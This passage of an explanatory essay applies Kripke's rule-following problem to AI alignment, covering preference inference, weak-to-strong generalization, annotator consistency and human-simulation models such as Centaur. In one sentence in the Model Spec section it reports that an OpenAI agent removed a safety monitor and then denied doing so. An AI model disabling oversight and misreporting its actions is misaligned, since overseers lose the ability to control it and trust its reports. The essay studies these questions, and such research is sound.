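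Kripke's sceptic could give the reasons a deviant reading, as he did with the instruction to count marbles. The experiment doesn't refute him, but it gives developers useful evidence about which reading a network tends to adopt. That evidence is limited because the "reasoning" was the explanation shown to the user, not the model's private reasoning, and because Kutasov and colleagues say their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't cover.

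### OpenAI's change to its Model Spec

OpenAI moved towards general principles in October 2026, when it revised the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions don't explicitly apply. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revised spec's five core values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules but kept a chain of command that determines which instructions take priority.

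The new text warns against two opposite mistakes. One is following instructions only literally, which makes a model least useful in the cases nobody anticipated. The other is privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which replaces that person's judgment with the model's. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would decide on reflection as a decision they have already made. Christiano's 2012 formalization, by contrast, takes the predicted result of a person's reflection as the AI's goal.

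The same approach applies to instructions from OpenAI, including the Spec itself. Models therefore have to interpret the document that tells them how to interpret instructions, and examples are one way to show them how. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, welcomes the longer discussion of the letter and spirit of instructions, but complains that in many of the new examples, several considerations support the same answer. Such examples don't teach a model what to do when considerations conflict. OpenAI says it is exploring new training methods to help models learn the values. It also admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. A week before the update, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

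## Can errors be separated from the rule?

Dora never learned to carry. When she adds two numbers, she writes the last digit of each column's total and drops the rest, so her answer to 19 + 19 is 28. She does this every time, even when she is rested and careful. Her answers perfectly fit a function that adds each column separately and never carries, although most people would say she is adding badly. People who encrypted messages by hand often used this function on purpose, because it let the recipient decode one digit at a time, and for them 28 was the correct answer.

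Kripke's error problem is to find the fact that makes 28 wrong for Dora and right for the clerk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same sum to show a problem for simple dispositionalism. If Dora's dispositions determine what she means by "+", she means the clerk's function, and 28 is correct. Her customers would disagree, so on the community view she adds badly. She may not even count as adding, because Kripke's test allows for slips but not for consistent disagreement. Looking inside her head may not help to distinguish her from the clerk, because neither of them needs a mechanism that holds the carry.

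The clerk's function may even be simpler than addition, because a machine that never carries needs only one state, while a machine that adds needs two. A follower of Lewis could reply that addition is more natural because it doesn't depend on how we write numbers. The result of Dora's method changes with the notation, and in binary she would get 0 for 19 + 19.

### Competence, performance and ideal conditions

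Linguists deal with a similar problem. In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know of their language, from performance, what they say and understand. Most people are confused by "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died". Linguists still count it as grammatical because it follows the same pattern as shorter sentences that everyone accepts, and they attribute the confusion to limited memory.

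This works well for Ana, who carries correctly in the morning and sometimes forgets by the evening. Dora's case is harder, because she could have a competence for addition that she performs badly, or a competence for the clerk's function that she performs well. Kripke objected that we understand "competence" only if we already understand what it is to follow a rule. Chomsky's distinction lets us attribute an answer to competence or to a performance error, but we still have to decide which applies to 28.

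A dispositionalist could say that the right answer is the one a person would give in ideal conditions. Kripke replied that this is circular if ideal conditions are defined as those in which the person gives the right answer, and he thought "a little experimentation" would show that nobody can define them any other way. Guardo (2012), in *Rule-Following, Ideal Conditions and Finkish Dispositions*, agrees that such a definition would be circular but notes that Kripke never argues that no other is possible. Someone might still find a definition that doesn't mention right answers.

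Guardo therefore argues that the dispositions this view needs do not exist. He relies on Lewis's account, on which a test reveals a thing's current dispositions only if the thing keeps the relevant internal properties during the test. Dora still answers 28 when she is rested and in a quiet place, and teaching her to carry would change those properties, just as a bigger brain would change Ana's.

### Warren's normal situations

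Jared Warren tries to define suitable conditions without mentioning meaning or correctness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that Jones means addition if she is stably disposed to answer with the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. A situation is normal if nothing, such as drunkenness or exhaustion, is interfering with her general cognitive functioning. Her disposition is stable if the ratio of answers that aren't the sum to answers that are tends towards zero as she faces more questions.

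Taken literally, the stability condition is too strict. Someone who always slips once in a hundred sums has a ratio of about 0.01 however many sums she does, so she wouldn't count as meaning addition. Warren could relax the condition by requiring only that wrong answers stay rare.

The encyclopedia's own objection is that someone could stably answer with sums while meaning a quus-like function and getting it wrong every time. A description of normal situations would have to rule this out for infinitely many functions, and it is hard to see how it could do so without saying that Jones means addition. Warren has a good reply, which is that the objection assumes his theory is false. On his theory, meaning addition consists in having the stable disposition to answer with sums, so nobody could have that disposition and mean something else.

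But the same reply commits Warren to saying that Dora means the clerk's function, because she is clear-headed and stably answers as the clerk does. His conditions separate Ana's occasional slips from her rule, but they can't treat a habit as a mistake if it persists in normal situations.

### Answers people take back

Suppose someone puts 19 marbles with another 19 and asks Dora to count them. She gets 38 and crosses out her written answer of 28. The clerk also counts 38 marbles but leaves his 28 alone, because the cipher has nothing to do with marbles. Although they answered every written sum alike, they are disposed to take back different answers.

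Blackburn suggested using such dispositions to define the right answer. Guardo objects that some people never take back their wrong answers and others take back right ones. The suggestion therefore fails as a general definition, because it would make a stubborn person's mistakes correct, but Dora's correction can still be good evidence about Dora.

Even so, her correction supports addition only if we trust the count more than the written sum. She could instead have decided that she had lost track of the marbles. Jackman would say that we should trust the count because it fits better with the rest of what she does, such as giving change and checking deliveries. That is convincing for arithmetic, where many independent checks agree. But if someone has a long talk with a friend and then changes their mind about whether an apology was sincere, they may have corrected a mistake or been talked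 out of the right answer.

### Why doing better than a person requires a theory of mistakes

An AI that copies Dora exactly will answer 28. Developers who want it to answer as she would without her mistakes need to know which of her answers are mistakes. In a 2015 post, Christiano argued that this problem remains even with unlimited data. In his "easy goal inference problem", the AI has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants.

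Christiano thought this question was wide open. A perfectly accurate model of a person only reproduces the person, so the usual way of improving a model, making its predictions more accurate, can't make the AI better than the person. To do better, the AI needs a model of human error that specifies which parts of the behaviour to keep, which he called "the main affair". He thought the usual crude error model, which assumes that people mostly choose the better option, was good enough for narrow tasks such as driving somewhere, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He also doubted that looking for what the brain optimizes would help, since the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success.

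Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. They describe a person with three mathematical objects:

- a policy π, which gives the person's action in every situation
- a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it
- a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and so contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion

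A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with a person's policy π if p(R) = π. The AI is given all of π, so the finitude problem doesn't arise, and it has to work out p and R. The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. So even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour doesn't rule out any account of what they want.

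An AI's regret is how far its results fall short of the best possible ones. Using an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever policy the AI follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst regret possible. The AI can't exclude that reward function, because the human's behaviour rules none out.

### Alice's choice

A poker hand from the paper's appendix illustrates this. Alice holds two kings against Bob. The shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, so she has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is one of 990 possible pairs. He has been betting very confidently. Alice can call or fold, and she calls.

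If we treat this hand as the only situation, her policy is simply "call". Armstrong and Mindermann identify three degenerate pairs that fit any policy, and here they look like this:

| Pair | Reward for calling | Reward for folding | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | 0 | 0 | Calls whatever the rewards are |
| (p_g, R_π) | 1 | 0 | Picks the action with the higher reward |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | −1 | 0 | Picks the action with the lower reward |

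In the first pair, Alice wants nothing and calls anyway. In the second, she wants exactly what she does and never makes a mistake. In the third, she wants to fold and always does the opposite of what she wants. The same three readings fit Dora, who might not care what she writes, might want to write exactly what she does, or might want to avoid writing 28 and fail every time.

There are also two sensible accounts of Alice with opposite rewards, and in both she should call. She may want to win money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win. Suppose that calling wins or loses her $100 and folding costs nothing. If she wants money and judges by the cards, her chance of winning is 989 in 990, so calling gains her about $99.80 on average. If she wants Bob to win and judges by his confidence, she may put her own chance at 30 per cent. She then expects to lose $40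 on average by calling, which is what she wants.

We could watch Alice on an evening when she knows Bob's cards. If we assume she acts sensibly on what she knows, that would show whether she plays for love or money. It wouldn't exclude the degenerate pairs, though, because we can build new ones from any larger policy. Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest looking at how she decides. A procedure that estimates her chances from the cards and calls when those chances are good would suggest that she wants money. But the parts of a brain aren't labelled, so an observer must first work out which part represents the cards.

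### Why simplicity doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs

Learners usually get around theorems of this kind by preferring simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by program length, as Kolmogorov did, and argue that this preference doesn't help.

Any compatible pair already contains the policy, since a short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", produces it. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each degenerate pair consists of the policy plus a short wrapper, such as "reward whatever the policy does and nothing else". The degenerate pairs are therefore close to the minimum:

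K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(any compatible pair) + c

Here K is program length, and c is a constant that is small in any reasonable programming language. An unreasonable language could let us write our preferred account as a single character, just as the language with "#" built in favoured quus.

A sensible account also has an opposite of almost the same length. If the planner p and the reward R fit a person's behavior, so do −p and −R, where −p reverses the sign of any reward it receives before planning. The two minus signs cancel, and they add very little to the length of the account. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person who pursues their goals fairly well from someone who has the opposite goals and pursues them fairly badly.

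Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible account is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A full account of someone's biases would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number changes what they will pay for chocolate, and why it changes what they will pay for wine by less. People also disagree, both across and within cultures, about which choices are irrational, so the account depends on who gives it. But the main result doesn't depend on the conjecture, because even if the sensible account were as simple as the others, simplicity would give no reason to choose it over them.

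Counting running time as well as program length doesn't remove the problem. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which excludes the three pairs in the table. But a combination that uses one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest could still meet this requirement.

The choice between accounts also affects what counts as manipulation. When someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advert, they wanted it according to one account, but according to another the advert pushed them into acting against their wishes. Both accounts predict the purchase, but an AI that serves the person's wishes as the first account describes them has a reason to show more adverts.

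### Replies that add assumptions

People do judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone doesn't supply these assumptions, so developers have to build them in.

One way to separate errors from the rule is to study people on tasks where their goal is already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting such behaviour and training a model to infer the reward directly from behaviour. If the training examples included people who forget to carry while trying to add, the model could learn to interpret 28 as a failed attempt at 38. The method assumes that people who share a goal make similar mistakes on new tasks, and someone must label the goals. Learning about errors from data has also been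 difficult. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a 2019 experiment on learning the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps, which ran into significant practical problems.

Another way to separate errors from the rule is to allow only certain kinds of error. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a language model's preferences and its imperfections in choosing together. This predicted new choices better than fitting the preferences alone or fitting the imperfections with the preferences held at their intended values. The joint fit is useful for forecasting, but its better predictions can't show that it separated the two correctly, because different pairs of preferences and imperfections can predict the same behaviour. The separation comes from the limited set of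 errors that the researchers allowed.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such an assumption can add. It is about people who are still finding out what they like, such as a viewer who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If we assume only that the viewer's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, an observer can identify the best option fairly well by guessing the viewer's most recent choice. But no method is guaranteed to learn how much the viewer prefers thrillers to comedies.

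Suppose instead that the viewer is Boltzmann-rational, which means they choose each option with probability proportional to exp(β × reward), where β measures how consistently they pick what they value. Their poor choices now carry information about the rewards. If β is 1 and they choose thrillers 73 per cent of the time and comedies 27 per cent, the reward for thrillers is higher by 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the rewards from such frequencies, once the scale is fixed, if the viewer's estimates of their own tastes become accurate over time. But if the viewer watched those comedies only because a friend insisted, the same calculation gives the wrong rewards.

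In tasks where actions lead to new situations, some ambiguity remains even if the AI has the right model of error. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that adding certain bonuses for reaching a situation, and matching penalties for leaving it, does not change how the agent behaves. This ambiguity is much milder than the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because the agent's best behaviour in that environment stays the same.

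### Testing people instead of watching them

Dora and the clerk could be told apart once someone brought out the marbles. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies when this kind of test is necessary. In its setup, a user repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates and learns from the results, but may misperceive them. An observer sees only the choices and has to decide whether the user is biased.

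Suppose the user sees a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. An option that really succeeds at rate μ then seems to succeed at rate

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

If u is 0.8 and v is 0.2, a restaurant that is good 90 per cent of the time seems good to the biased diner 74 per cent of the time, while one that is good half the time seems good half the time. An unbiased diner in a town where the true rates are 74 and 50 per cent would learn the same things as the biased diner and make each choice with the same probability. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the two diners start with the same beliefs and use the same method of choosing, an observer cannot tell them apart, however long they watch.

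Confirmation bias works differently, because how the user sees a result depends on what they already believe. An observer can test for it by making the user's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user will give up on the option, but a biased user who is confident enough will explain the failures away and keep choosing it. Biechy and colleagues calculate how many failures the test needs for a chosen error rate. The test can't detect a user who sometimes misses successes but always recognizes failures, because that user will respond to the forced failures just as an unbiased user would. It is still an open question whether an observer could ever detect confirmation bias without intervening.

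The test also requires the observer to know what a failure is, which is harder with apologies than with restaurants.

### Does a student copy its teacher's mistakes?

Most developers train a model on human answers instead of trying to infer a reward function from a person's behaviour. They hope the model learns what people meant without also learning their mistakes. Experiments can partly settle whether it does.

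Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by letting a small model play the part of the human. They trained the small model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do. Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

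PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In one image-recognition test, the supervisor got 56.6 per cent right, the student got 64.2 per cent, and the student's ceiling was 74.9 per cent. The student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or about 42 per cent, whereas it would have recovered none if it had copied all the supervisor's mistakes.

In the main experiments, which used models from the GPT-4 family, students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. They usually recovered only about a tenth when predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, the task closest to how developers use human judgment. The students did copy some mistakes. When a student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as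 it learned the supervisor's errors.

Adding a training term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels, raised typical recovery on language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent for the widest gap between models. This helps if the student's own answer is right where the label is wrong, but if the student picked up the same mistake in its earlier training, the added confidence could strengthen it.

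### Random slips and systematic errors

An appendix to the same paper bears directly on Ana and Dora. Burns and colleagues made sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. When the errors were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels, because the errors had no pattern for it to learn. When the errors followed a pattern the student could easily reproduce, it was hardly more accurate than its labels. When the researchers added random errors to labels that already had patterned ones, the student removed the random errors and ended up about as accurate as the original labels.

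So a student can learn to add from Ana, who forgets to carry in one sum out of twenty for no particular reason. A student that learns from Dora, who never carries, will only copy that error more closely as it sees more examples.

The researchers also put the supervisor's answer into each question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" This made copying trivial, and average recovery fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. This result is a warning about stronger models, which may be very good at predicting what people will say. In the main experiments, larger students agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did. But those supervisors were small language models. Human mistakes may be easier for a large model to represent, since its training text is full of them.

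Later theoretical work makes the distinction more exact. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that a student can filter out the random variation in its teacher's labels, but is still limited by anything the teacher is structurally unable to represent. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyse a simple image-recognition network and find the same rise and fall that Burns and colleagues saw. With plenty of data, the student corrects the labels early in training, but training it too long can undo the improvement. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against training the student too long on weak labels.

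Systematic errors often come from unrepresentative examples. A teacher that has nearly always seen cows in pastures and camels in deserts may judge the animal partly by the background. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study students trained on labels from such a teacher. In their model, a student with enough labels always improves on the teacher if unusual cases, such as cows in deserts, are equally common in the teacher's data and the student's. If the proportions differ, the student can fail to improve even with unlimited labels. In experiments, it helped to retrain the student on the examples it was most confident about, which did not require marking the unusual cases.

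*Trust Functions* (2026) tries to remove bad labels before the student trains on them. A small network uses the teacher's internal state to predict whether each label is correct, and the student trains only on labels that pass. The filter is itself a model of mistakes, so it needs to learn from examples of correct labels.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that some such outside information is necessary in the cases it studies. The student in the paper can learn from several supervisors, and it inherits only the errors it can represent. In one example, two groups of supervisors are equally accurate, with an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 after learning from one group and 6 after learning from the other. Li and Cai also construct two situations that nobody can tell apart without correct answers, even with any number of unlabelled examples. Learning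 from a given supervisor makes the student better than that supervisor in one situation and worse in the other.

A limited number of correct answers can settle the choice. The number needed depends on the differences between supervisors that remain unresolved, not on how complex the student's representation is. The proofs cover linear learners, which are much simpler than language models.

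## How stable and predictable are human judgments?

Ana will answer 125 to "68 + 57" on almost any day. But if asked on Monday and again on Friday whether a customer's apology was sincere, she may give two different answers, even though she learned nothing in between. If she does, she isn't computing a function of the question alone. This can happen with questions that take a minute to answer, and researchers can measure how often it does.

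### Consistency and agreement

A test-retest study measures each person's consistency by asking the same people the same questions twice, some time apart. Agreement between raters measures how closely different people's answers to the same question match. Two people can disagree on every question even if each of them gives the same answers both times.

Researchers who collect labels for AI systems usually check only agreement between raters. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language technology reported a retest. Retests take time and money, and according to *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020), they can also add biases, for instance when tired annotators relax their standards.

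A person's consistency limits how well any copy of that person can score. Suppose Ana says "yes" to a certain question with probability q each time she hears it, whatever she said before. Her answers on two occasions then match with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

If a person has a 90 per cent chance of answering "yes" each time she is asked a question, independently of her earlier answers, she will give the same answer on two occasions 82 per cent of the time. A copy that varies exactly as she does will also match her 82 per cent of the time. A copy that always answers "yes" will match her 90 per cent of the time, and no copy can do better without information about what made her say "no" on a given day. Researchers often treat the retest figure as the standard for a perfect copy, but a copy that is steadier than the person can exceed it. The retest figure can also be misleadingly high if people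 remember their first answers, or misleadingly low if their views really change between the two tests.

### Repeated labels

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators used a five-point scale to compare pairs of responses in form, in meaning and overall. When they rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the two responses in reverse order, their scores changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Different annotators agreed less well, with a rank correlation of 0.69 for form and 0.45 for meaning. A rank correlation is 1 when two people put everything in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. These annotators seem to have had stable standards that differed from person to person.

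*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) found nearly the opposite. Annotators scored how subjective various texts were, and two of them later scored some of the texts again. The first scores had shown little agreement between annotators. The second time, the two annotators' scores had a correlation of 0.68, higher than the correlation between either annotator's own first and second scores. The researchers had deliberately included texts with large disagreements in the second round, so some improvement was likely by chance alone, because extreme scores tend not to recur. But the annotators may also have changed their idea of what they were scoring. An interviewee in *Data Annotation as Measurement* described this happening to people as they work through data.

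Precise instructions can remove most of the disagreement. For *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how AI systems that control robots respond to risks, two experts separately marked 400 responses as passes or failures on specific points, such as whether the response identified the source of the danger. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

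Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two experts scored between 0.97 and 1.

Stigma about mental illness is a vaguer concept to label. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators all agreed on 62 per cent of items. When a new annotator joined two of them for the next round, the figure fell to 39 per cent. The new annotator found stigma in two thirds of the items, while the other two found it in 30 and 25 per cent. The judgments of a model trained on this group's labels would depend heavily on who was in the group.

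Developers often deal with disagreement by pooling many people's labels. *BRIGHTER* (2025), a collection of texts labelled for emotion in 28 languages, explains that pooled labels become more repeatable as more people contribute, even though the individuals agree with each other no more than before. Pooling gives a learner a stable target, but that target is the group's verdict, and perhaps no member of the group would agree with it in every case.

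### The same question in different words

People also respond to features of a question that shouldn't matter. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. One group read that the first programme would "save" 200 people for certain, and 72 per cent chose it over a gamble. Another group read that under the same programme 400 people would "die", and only 22 per cent chose it. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the people would have switched programmes had they read the other wording.

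If the exact wording of a question is part of the input, a person whose answer changes with the wording might still compute a function, but one that gives conflicting answers to equivalent questions. If equivalent wordings count as the same input, that person doesn't compute a function. A developer who wants to copy people's judgments has to decide which wording brings out the judgment worth copying.

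*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) argues that alignment researchers should study such effects with experiments on people. It suggests that asking "Do you prefer A or B?" may produce worse answers than asking it in light of a particular argument. This matters for amplification because the person or model that writes the subquestions also chooses their wording.

### Experts who disagree about research

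AI developers would like models to judge safety research, which has no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how far experienced people agree on such judgments. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 prompts. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience took part, and four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

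Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals they preferred 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards, researchers agreed with those from the other pair 49 per cent of the time, so discussion alone didn't help. This agreement reached 68 per cent only when the researcher reported strong confidence in the judgment after the discussion.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a highly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimated that other researchers would agree with these labels 77 per cent of the time. To get this figure, they compared the two proposals' scores from researchers who had not discussed them with the labeller, even if the two scores came from different researchers. The more usual method, which compares two scores from the same researcher,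 gives 83 per cent, but they could use it for only 50 of the 92 pairs.

The 77 per cent applies to cases that Baig and colleagues chose because they were clear. For most pairs of proposals, there may be no shared expert verdict for a model to learn. The study didn't retest anyone without a discussion in between, so it can't distinguish researchers who held different views from researchers who would have changed their own scores a week later.

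Recordings of the discussions give some idea of why the researchers disagreed. About 37 per cent of the disagreements came from misreadings, confusing text, uncertainty about how far a proposal answered its prompt, or ignorance of earlier work. More time and information might well resolve these. Another 23 per cent came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work. In 21 per cent, the researchers gave different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success, and those disagreements might remain even under ideal conditions.

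The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60 per cent of the time, and the others performed no better than chance. Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. A model that imitates human judgment can therefore be unstable in ways that the people it imitates are not.

### Centaur, a model of people in experiments

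*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, the largest attempt to learn how people choose. The team rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had done so far. They left a tenth of the participants out of training and used them for testing.

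The table converts their scores into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to the choice a person actually made.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialized cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Task with three options, new to Centaur | 66% | 54% | 38% |
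| Logical reasoning, a new domain | 19% | 15% | n/a |

In the second test, participants repeatedly chose between two options that usually led to different places with different rewards. Centaur's training data included a version of this task with spaceships, and the test version used magic carpets instead. The third test used a task with three options. Centaur's training data included tasks with two options and tasks with more than three, but none with exactly three.

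A model shouldn't be expected to predict human choices with 100 per cent accuracy, because people facing the same choice don't all do the same thing. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) therefore uses a cognitive model fitted to people's choices as a rough stand-in for the human baseline, rather than treating perfect prediction as the standard.

Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur through three experiments without giving it any human choices to follow. In the spaceship task, some people repeat whatever choice brought a reward last time, and others work out which ship tends to go where. Centaur's runs included both strategies and mixtures of them, in proportions similar to those among people. Centaur had learned to imitate a population, and each run resembled a different member of it.

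*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) was less favourable to Centaur. On three tasks, the model predicted people's next choices well, but the behaviour it generated by itself differed systematically from theirs. Small differences can build up when a model acts alone, because it bases each new choice on its own earlier choices instead of the person's real ones.

### Does Centaur follow the instructions?

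Other critics doubt that Centaur responds to the task at all. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu trace much of its advantage over cognitive models to patterns in the sequence of past choices. Centaur beat those models even when Xie and Zhu gave it no task, and it did worse than the models on other tasks when Xie and Zhu removed the past choices.

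Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur further on the four tasks where it had predicted people best. In separate tests, they removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with one to answer "J" every time. With only the choices, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two of the four tasks. With the instruction to answer "J", it beat them on all four, although a model that followed that instruction would have predicted people's choices very badly.

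People have habits, and a good copy should learn them from past choices. Liu and Ding also found that Centaur predicted best with the original text, so it was using some of the other information too. But their experiment separates two functions that ordinary tests cannot. One uses the instructions to choose as a person would, and the other mostly continues the pattern of earlier choices. The two make similar predictions when the instructions and the choices agree, as they did throughout the training data. Centaur's good scores on new participants therefore ruled out many worse candidates but did not show which of these two it had learned.

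*Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition and behaves in wildly implausible ways under absurd instructions. The paper also objects that prediction isn't explanation, as does *Not Even Wrong* (2025), which describes Centaur as a model of behaviour without cognition. This objection matters more to psychologists than to developers who only want the right outputs, but those developers still have reason to care about the mechanism, because it determines what the model will do on untested inputs.

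Even if Centaur is not a reliable substitute for people, it may still be useful for developing theories of how they choose. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents designed fifty experiments, ran each on 25 participants simulated by Centaur, and developed theories from the results. Some of these theories also predicted choices in human experiments that the agents had not seen.

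### Copies of particular people

Centaur doesn't know who it is imitating beyond what a participant has done in the current session. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tried to copy individuals. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, and a language model then had to answer survey questions as that person would. Two weeks later the participants answered the same questions again. In the original 2024 version, the simulations reached 85 per cent of the participants' own consistency. The researchers have since repeated the work with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5. These are the updated results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes:

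| Source of the predicted answer | Matches the person's first answer |
|---|---|
| The most common answer among participants | 59.3% |
| Simulation with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Simulation with the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same information, with a model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

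The simulation with both sources scores 72.8, which is 92 per cent of the person's own consistency of 79.5. Always giving the most common answer, which requires knowing nothing about the individual, would score 75 per cent on the same measure. The simulation therefore covers only about two thirds of the distance from that baseline to the person's own consistency.

Park and colleagues also estimated how much of the remaining gap was due to inconsistency. They used a standard correction by the psychologist Charles Spearman:

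corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(person's consistency × simulation's consistency)

For questions with ordered answers, this raised the correlation between simulations and people from 0.64 to 0.74. A simulation that captured everything stable about a person would reach 1, so these simulations still missed something stable about the participants.

The interviews didn't improve predictions of participants' choices in games played for real money, such as how much to share with a stranger. The average error was 0.27 with demographic facts alone and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Participants' own choices differed by an average of 0.21 when they were retested. A model that accurately reproduces what people say about politics and religion may therefore be bad at predicting what they do.

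### Digital twins on new questions

*Twin-2K-500* (2025) provides answers from over 2,000 people to more than 500 questions each, so that researchers can build "digital twins", or simulations of those individuals. The first twins predicted people's answers to held-out questions from the same survey with 72 per cent accuracy, which is 88 per cent of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers when retested.

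Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from fairness to luxury goods, and gave their twins the same 164 measures. They calculated a twin's accuracy as one minus the distance between its answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 is off by one sixth of the range, so its accuracy is 83 per cent.

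The twins were 74.8 per cent accurate, slightly better than in the earlier test. But simulations given only 14 demographic facts about the person scored 74.6 per cent, simulations given no information about the person scored 73.4, and random answers scored 62.9. Most of the twins' accuracy came from general patterns in how people answer.

Peng and colleagues also checked how well the twins captured differences between people. For each measure, they correlated the twins' answers with the people's. The correlation averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for simulations given demographic facts and 0.08 for those given no information. So the 500 answers carried some information about individuals, but not much of it was useful for the new questions. The twins' answers also tended to be too rational and to follow stereotypes.

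Park and colleagues got better results, but these are hard to compare directly because they used different models, interviews and questions. The difference may arise because a person's stated attitudes predict their other stated attitudes better than they predict how the person responds to an unfamiliar story or choice. As well as comparing individual answers, *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) examines whether twins' answers to a personality questionnaire fall into the same clusters as people's answers.

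### Imitating a distribution

If Ana isn't consistent, a developer can describe her with probabilities instead of single answers:

P(answer | question, situation)

The situation might include the question's wording, the time of day and what she has just read. This description is still a function, but it outputs probabilities. It accounts for her changes of mind. However, many such functions fit every answer she has given, and the probabilities don't show which of her answers are mistakes.

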